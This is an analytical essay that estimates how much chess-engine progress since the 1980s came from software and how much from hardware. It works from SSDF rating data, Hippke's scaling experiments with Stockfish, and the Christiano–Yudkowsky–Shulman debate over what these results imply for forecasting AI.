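| 80 | 52% | 43% |
| 88 | 47% | 37% |
| 100 | 40% | 29% |

With SSDF's 1995 figure for the rating gain per doubling of speed, and the better speed ratio of 240, software and hardware each account for 554 points. At the same ratio, software's share would be 57 percent at 60 points per doubling and 29 percent at 100, while Grace's own range of 0 to 30 points would make it at least 79 percent. Even a ratio of 240 is probably too low, because after 1990 it counts only clock speed, and an Athlon does more work per clock cycle than a 68030. Each extra doubling would move more points from software to hardware.

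SSDF tests some programs on more than one computer, so both uncertain numbers can be avoided. The long list in *The SSDF rating list, 2020-07, in memoriam Tony Hedlund* (Sandin and Haworth, 2020) has 31 cases of the same program on successive test computers between the 486 and the Athlon. The average gains can be added together.

| Change of computer | Programs compared | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
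| 486 (50–66 MHz) to Pentium 90 MHz | 8 | 69 |
| Pentium 90 MHz to Pentium 200 MHz | 5 | 79 |
| Pentium 200 MHz to K6-2 450 MHz | 5 | 69 |
| K6-2 450 MHz to Athlon 1200 MHz | 13 | 90 |

Together, the four hardware changes added about 310 points. The top rating rose by 700 points between the end of 1993, when Genius 2.0 led on the 486, and the end of 2007. Software therefore contributed about 390 points, or 56 percent. The result is approximate because programs gained widely different amounts from the same hardware change. Moving from the K6-2 to the Athlon added 49 points to Chess Tiger 15's rating and 135 to Gandalf 4.32h's.

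For the years before 1993, Grottling expected the two changes from the 68000 to the 68030 to add 224 points, and said the results were close to this. The 68030 and the 486 seem to have been about equally strong, since the Mephisto Genius on a 68030 is rated 2196, between Genius 1 and Genius 2 on the 486. If so, hardware added roughly 530 points between 1985 and 2007, or 48 percent of the total.

Grace's estimate of "approximately half" therefore holds up better than her evidence for it. Prost's explanation does not hold up, at least for these years, because faster computers account for only about half of the rise. The stretched rating gaps that SSDF's critics complained about should not affect this split much, because the total gain and hardware's part both come from the same list. The stretching would matter for an estimate that took its points per doubling from another source, such as Belle.

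SSDF's long use of the Athlon provides another check. From the end of 2001 to the end of 2007, the top rating on that one computer rose from 2709 to 2935. Apart from chance and changes in the pool of opponents, all 226 points came from software, including the opening books. That is 38 points a year, more than half the long-run rate.

### The jump of 2008

The top rating then rose by 303 points in one year, from 2935 to 3238. Deep Rybka 3 had replaced Rybka 2.3.1, and SSDF had replaced the Athlon with the Q6600, which had twice the clock speed, four processor cores instead of one, and a 64-bit operating system. Grace noted that, judging from SSDF's graph alone, the new computer could have accounted for the whole increase.

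She found two reasons to think it did not. The average program on the list had gained 120 points at the time of the change, well short of 303. Rybka's arrival also coincided with large jumps on the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL) and the Chess Engine Grand Tournament (CEGT), two other rating lists that had kept their hardware the same. CCRL had matched its overall level to SSDF's in 2006, but this does not affect the gaps between its ratings.

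Subtracting 120 from 303 leaves 183 points for Rybka, which is probably too high. SSDF later tested Deep Rybka 3 on the old Athlon, where it was rated 3066, according to ChessBase. This was 141 points above Rybka 2.3.1 on the same computer and 161 below Deep Rybka 3 on the Q6600. The new program and the new computer thus contributed almost equally, although the 141 has a margin of about ±56 because Deep Rybka 3 had played only 190 games on the Athlon. By July 2020, after more games, the estimates were 149 points for the program and 122 for the computer.

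| Source | Computer | Rybka 3's lead over an earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| SSDF, as reported by ChessBase | Athlon, one processor | 141 |
| SSDF, July 2020 | Athlon, one processor | 149 |
| CCRL, May 2009 | One processor | 162 |
| CCRL, May 2009 | Four processors | 122 |
| CEGT, November 2008 | Four processors | about 80 |

The CCRL figures come from *CCRL update (15th May 2009)* (Banks, 2009), which compares Rybka 3 with the slightly older Rybka 2.2n2. The CEGT figure comes from *CEGT* (Schüle, 2008) and is based on games played at SSDF's pace. Rybka 3's lead was smaller on four processors than on one, so there is no single correct way to divide the jump between software and hardware. The new program added about 140 to 150 points on the Athlon. It might have added only 80 to 120 on a four-processor machine, in which case hardware would account for more of the 303.

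The Q6600 also shows that points per doubling is not a constant. In the July 2020 list, the 13 programs rated on both the Athlon and the Q6600 were rated 114 points higher on the Q6600 on average, close to the 120 that Grace used. With twice the clock speed and four times as many cores, the Q6600 had about eight times the raw capacity, or three doublings. That comes to 38 points per doubling, about half of SSDF's old figure. Going by forum folklore, the gain should have been 140 points, or 170 with the 30 that Grace allowed for the 64-bit system. Extra cores are harder for a chess program to use than a faster clock, because the cores have to share one search.

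Comparing the computers required games between them that some observers considered pointless. In the thread where Lejeune collected the first results, Norm Pollock objected that a program on the Q6600 had an enormous advantage over one on the Athlon, and he wanted SSDF to start a separate list. Deep Shredder 11 on the Q6600 had beaten Junior 10.1 on the Athlon by 32–8. Tony Thomas replied that without such games the new list would have no connection to the old one. The games also made it possible to measure the jump from the Athlon to the Q6600.

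### A four-year discontinuity

AI Impacts wanted to know how often technologies leap ahead of their previous trend, as a guide to whether AI might do the same. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a leap in years. It divides the latest gain by the average yearly gain up to that point, then subtracts the number of years the latest gain took.

The top SSDF rating rose from 1631 in 1984 to 2935 in 2007, an average of 56.7 points a year. At that rate, the 303-point gain in 2008 would have taken 5.3 years. It took one year, which put the rating 4.3 years ahead of the trend, and AI Impacts reported a four-year discontinuity. AI Impacts considers a discontinuity substantial if it is at least ten years, and it found none that large between 1984 and 2018. A ten-year discontinuity in 2008 would have required a gain of about 620 points, enough for the new leader to score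 97 percent against the old one.

Chess progress looks regular compared with other technologies that AI Impacts studied. Its update *I. The search for discontinuities* reports ten events, across 37 trends, that each clearly brought more than a century of progress at once. AI Impacts had looked for technologies likely to contain such leaps, so the ten events do not indicate how common leaps are in general.

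SSDF's upgrade schedule exaggerated the jump in 2008. Home computers had been getting faster throughout the seven years that SSDF kept the Athlon, and that improvement appeared on the list all at once. AI Impacts acknowledged that new hardware had caused part of the jump but did not separate out that part. On the Athlon alone, Rybka 3's 141-point gain equals 3.7 years of progress at the 2001–2007 rate, a discontinuity of less than three years.

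Earlier changes of computer produced smaller increases in the top rating. It rose by 134 points in 1999, when the K6-2 arrived, and by 102 in 2001, with the Athlon. Based on the same-program comparisons, the hardware accounted for about 69 and 90 of those points, respectively.

Grace, writing in 2013, described a large jump in 2008 "and then no progress since". That was accurate for the leaders of SSDF's list but less so for the programs behind them. Karlsson (2010) reported in *SSDF Rating List 2010-09-09* that Hiarcs 13.1 was 88 points stronger than Deep Hiarcs 12 on the same computer. SSDF's leader was also not necessarily the strongest engine in the world. Grace named Houdini as the top-rated program of the time, but it does not appear near the top of SSDF's July 2020 list.

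Later lists made her remark outdated. On the July 2020 list, Stockfish 9 has a rating of 3444 on the Q6600, the computer that SSDF introduced in 2008, and Deep Rybka 3 has 3194 on the same computer. Software had therefore added 250 points.

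## Direct tests of old and new engines since 2020

SSDF's top rating reflects both better engines and faster computers, but an experimenter can hold either the engine or the amount of computing fixed. A match between two engines with equal computing measures the difference in their software, and testing one engine with two amounts of computing shows how much the extra computing improves its play. The experimenter can also adjust the computing given to one engine until the match is even. The ratio between the two engines' amounts then gives the software gain as a multiple of computing, without any rating scale.

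Bob Hyatt, the author of the engine Crafty, ran a simple test of its old and new versions in 2010. According to the blog post *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?*, Crafty 23.4 was 360 points stronger than the 1995 version on the same hardware. SSDF's top rating rose by 921 points over those 15 years, so Crafty's software gain equals 39 percent of the rise. But Crafty was only one engine, and the best programs may have improved faster.

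### A modern engine at old speeds

Most of the later tests were posted on LessWrong, a discussion forum with a strong interest in AI. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) examined how far chess software had lagged behind the available computers. He simulated old machines by limiting the number of positions that Stockfish 8, an engine from 2016, could search, and played 10,000 games against slower copies of it and against older engines. He estimated that Stockfish 8 would reach a rating of 2850 at tournament pace on a 100 MHz 486 from 1994. That was about Garry Kasparov's rating when, as world champion, he lost in 1997 to Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer with 480 special-purpose chess chips. The simulation favoured Stockfish by including 1 GB of memory, which Hippke acknowledged was "almost unheard of" on a 486.

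Hippke (2021), in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, repeated the experiment, described the method more fully, and compared the results with SSDF's yearly leaders. Hippke started from Stockfish 8's CCRL rating of 3302 at about 17.5 million positions per move, then halved the number of positions 12 times and measured the rating loss at each step by having the engine play a slower copy of itself.

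| Positions searched per move | Rating | Average loss per halving since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 | |
| 1.1 million | 3205 | 24 |
| 68,000 | 2802 | 101 |
| 4,300 | 1903 | 225 |

The figure of 70 points per doubling that SSDF and others had used fits only the middle of this range. The individual steps are noisy, since the first halving lowered the rating by 14 points in a match of 100 games, which has a margin of error of about ±30 points even if 80 percent of the games are draws. But the overall pattern is much too large to be due to chance. Draws probably cause some of the flattening, as they do at the top of SSDF's list.

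The gain from each doubling of search also starts to shrink earlier in some engines than in others. In a similar experiment that Hippke cites, Houdini 3 gained 70 points per doubling up to about four million positions per move, while Stockfish 8 was already gaining less than that at about one million. Lc0 gained slightly more than Stockfish from additional computing but lost more when Hippke slowed it down.

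Hippke concluded from the second experiment that Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's level on a home computer of 1997, about ten years before the PC programs of the time did. Going by his own figures, the date should probably be earlier. By interpolation, the engine needs to search about 83,000 positions a move to reach a rating of 2850. Hippke lists a 33 MHz 386 from 1989 as searching 1,000 positions a second, so it would need 83 seconds, well within the three minutes a move allowed in tournament play. A good computer of 1997 would need only a few seconds. Hippke may have treated positions per move as positions per second when he dated the result. If so, the gap was longer than ten years, although a real 386 would also have been short of memory.

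He also thought the 2008 jump in the comparison series was peculiar to SSDF's list, although CCRL and CEGT had recorded one too.

### Christiano's two comparisons

*How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (Christiano, 2021) divides chess progress into three parts: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had discussed the question with Carl Shulman, who studies the future of AI. Slowing down a new engine answers only half of the question, so Christiano offered up to $10,000 for an experiment that would also speed up an old one.

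He proposed two matches between engines from different periods. In the first, the old engine runs on the hardware of its time, and the experimenter finds the least computing power the new engine needs to beat it. This measures how much software has improved at the task the old programmers faced, though it may understate what programmers could have achieved, since few still write for slow machines. In the second, the new engine runs on modern hardware, and the experimenter finds how much computing power the old engine needs to match it. This measures the combined effect of better software and adaptation to larger computers.

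Hippke attempted the second comparison in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). Fritz was the obvious choice, but no version from before 2001 worked with the standard interface for automatic matches, so he used Rebel 6 from the mid-1990s. It lost all 1,000 games against a current Stockfish, which shows only that the gap is very large. Hippke had estimated the rating difference at 1,129 points with Rebel on its original Pentium, and expected one draw in 2,199 games at that difference. Elo's formula gives about one in 330, or about three in 1,000. Three expected draws could easily fail to appear, particularly if the engines repeated games because they had no opening books. Hippke suggested that SSDF could run a better test by moving an old program to a new computer, and named Lars Sandin as the contact.

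Hippke obtained a usable number by choosing engines closer together in age. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computing as Stockfish 13, from 2021, for an even match. Desktop processors became about eight times as fast in the same period. Giving Stockfish 3 eight times as much computing raised its rating by 189 points, or 63 per doubling. These results come from games of 30 seconds or less, and Hippke assumed that longer games would give similar results.

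Hippke credited algorithms with 50 to 70 percent of the progress, which is probably too low. He divided the 189 points gained from hardware by the rating gap between the two versions, which was 379 on CCRL's list and 631 in the Stockfish team's own tests. But both gaps compare the versions on equal hardware, so they include only the software gain. Total progress is that gain plus the 189 points, which makes software's share 67 percent with CCRL's figure and 77 percent with the Stockfish team's. The speed ratios give a similar result without using ratings. Software was worth five doublings of speed and hardware three, so software contributed 62.5 percent.

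The 631-point rating gap is less credible than the 379-point gap. Five doublings at 63 points each add up to 315 points, which is reasonably close to 379 but only half of 631. Hippke also concluded that tests between versions of the same engine inflate the differences.

### Why the two answers differ

In a December 2021 comment on Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Christiano used Hippke's graphs to compare engines over a longer interval, from the version of Fritz that won the 1995 world computer championship to Stockfish 8. He found that modern software would have won that championship with about one-fiftieth of the winner's computing, while modern hardware would have cut the cost by far more than a factor of 1,000. A factor of 50 is 5.6 doublings and a factor of 1,000 is ten, so software accounts for at most 36 percent of the combined gain in doublings at the 1995 level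 of play.

SSDF ratings give a rough check on the factor of 50. The leader at the end of 1995 is rated 2306 on a 90 MHz Pentium. On Hippke's curve, Stockfish 8 reaches that rating by searching about 11,000 positions a move. Scaling up his speed for a 75 MHz Pentium suggests that the 90 MHz model could search about 1.3 million positions in three minutes, roughly 120 times as many. This assumes that SSDF and CCRL ratings are equivalent, but it suggests that Christiano's figure has the right order of magnitude and may be somewhat low.

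Christiano got the opposite answer at 2015 playing strength, where software looked far more important than hardware because no practical amount of computing would bring the old program up to modern strength.

Diminishing returns explain most of this difference. The amount of extra computing needed to match a 100-point software improvement depends on how much the engine still gains from speed. At the bottom of Hippke's table, one doubling adds 335 points, so an engine can make up a 100-point deficit with about 23 percent more computing. At the top, 16 times as much computing adds only 97 points, so making up the same deficit takes slightly more than that. If an old engine's rating levels off before it reaches its rival's, no amount of computing is enough.

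Old programs may also level off early for reasons that their programmers could have fixed. Hippke noted that almost all engines before about 1996 used several processor cores inefficiently or not at all. A programmer given a modern computer in 1995 would have rewritten the engine to use it. Testing the original program therefore overstates how much of the progress required new ideas rather than time spent adapting old ones.

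Learned evaluations complicate the comparison further. One commenter on Christiano's post objected that a modern neural network might run on an old computer but that nobody could have trained it there. Christiano chose Stockfish 8 partly for this reason, since Stockfish adopted a neural network only in version 12. Even ordinary engines benefit from the computers used to develop them. In a forum thread by Blass, Czub and Kominek (2025), *The future of computer chess*, Kominek pointed out that the Stockfish team uses what is effectively a supercomputer to build a program for desktops and phones. He thought the contributions of hardware and software could not be completely separated, because each had made the other's advances possible. Matched computing budgets remove the difference in playing speed, but the measured software gain still includes the benefit of the computing used in development.

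### The argument over what follows for AI

Yudkowsky's essay concerned a different forecast, a report by Ajeya Cotra published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The report estimated when computers would be powerful enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the broad abilities of a human mind. It assumed that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a task every two to three years. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued that the computing required depends on what researchers know, and that nobody can chart the growth of that knowledge as they chart hardware. If the report's assumption held generally, he argued, programmers using the methods of 2006 should have been able to match AlphaGo, the 2016 program that beat a top professional at Go, with only 8 to 16 times its computing.

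Shulman defended the attention to hardware, arguing that computing had grown by many orders of magnitude while the human labour devoted to AI had grown by only a few. He thought hardware explained more of the progress once one allowed for software that existed only because larger computers had made it worthwhile. He cited Christiano's chess work as one of several kinds of evidence.

Vanessa Kosoy replied that a constant number of researchers still produces a steady stream of better algorithms, so slow growth in their number did not make software unimportant. She asked whether alpha-beta search, the classic method of chess programs, could match AlphaGo with any reasonable amount of extra computing. Mark Xu suggested that more computing helps each algorithm within a certain range and adds little beyond it. Old and new algorithms might perform similarly with little computing, and the main benefit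 of the new ones would be that they keep improving with more. Kosoy accepted that this could make progress predictable, but doubted that one smooth relation would hold across very different algorithms.

Charlie Steiner thought chess counted against Shulman's inference. If a fixed engine needs exponentially more computing for each further gain, rapid growth in computing does not show that hardware drove most of the progress. He read the following formula off Christiano's graph by eye, leaving out the constants:

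rating = ln(ln(computing)) + time

The second term stands for software, which improves at a constant rate. If computing grows exponentially, ln(computing) rises in proportion to time, and the formula becomes ln(time) + time. Its growth rate is 1/time + 1, where the shrinking 1/time comes from hardware and the constant 1 from software. Hardware therefore dominates early and software later, even though computing grows at the same exponential rate throughout. Steiner offered this as a rough guess, and it doesn't account for the software adaptation that interested Shulman and Christiano.

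Shulman answered that new algorithms also work poorly on old hardware, as one would expect if much software work consists of adapting to bigger machines. Steiner replied that modern Stockfish, given equal resources, beat historical engines until the computers became too small to load it. Hippke's results partly support both statements. Stockfish 8 keeps a large advantage on 1990s computers, but in his first experiment the gap narrowed on machines as old as the 386.

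Christiano emphasized that a chess project with software from 20 years in the future could have spent 50 times less on computing than the leader. He took this as evidence of how much advantage a developer with much better algorithms would have, but noted that the ratio would be more extreme against Deep Blue. Spread evenly over 20 years, a factor of 50 means that the required computing halved every 3.5 years, somewhat slower than Cotra assumed.

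That result does not answer Yudkowsky's objection, which is about reaching new levels with old methods. The second comparison supports his objection, because no single halving time describes both the computing needed to play at the 1995 level and the computing needed to play at the 2015 level. Cotra's reply narrows the disagreement, because her definition gave a large team of good researchers two to five years to adapt to the extra computing. No chess experiment has tested that case, since Hippke and Christiano used the old engines unmodified.

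### Two statistical estimates

Economists have tried to measure the same effects from historical data. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) finds that a tenfold increase in computing power is associated with 242 more Elo points, which works out to about 73 points per doubling (242 × log₁₀ 2).

Such a regression can attribute software gains to hardware, because both improved over the same years. Suppose that hardware adds 70 points per doubling and software adds 25 points a year, as the SSDF data suggest for 1985 to 2007, and that computing doubles every 2.8 years. A regression of ratings on computing alone would then give 140 points per doubling, of which 70 come from hardware and 70 from 2.8 years of software progress. Adding the year as a second variable helps only when hardware departs from its usual trend. Shulman made the same point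 about computing and labour, observing that one cannot tell which of two perfectly correlated series contributed more.

The estimate of 73 shows no obvious sign of this error, since it is close to SSDF's same-program figure of about 70 and to the 63 that Hippke measured for Stockfish 3. But a single average doesn't show that each further doubling adds less. The estimate is about three times the gain that Stockfish 8 got from each doubling at the top of its range.

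Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, work in the other direction and convert Stockfish's Elo gains into equivalent speed-ups. They can then compare the growth in software efficiency with the research effort behind it. With natural logarithms, their constant of 142.987 gives this conversion:

equivalent speed-up = e^(Elo gain / 142.987)

A doubling of speed is then worth 99 points. The 379 points between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 on CCRL's list correspond to a speed-up of e^2.65, or about 14. The 631 points from the Stockfish team's own tests correspond to a speed-up of about 83. The two sources differ by a factor of about six, and neither matches the speed-up of 32 that Hippke measured in a direct match.

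Using the constant also means assuming that a point corresponds to the same proportional speed-up at every level. Stockfish 8 needed 16 times as much computing to gain the last 97 points at the top of Hippke's table, but the formula gives a factor of two for that gain.
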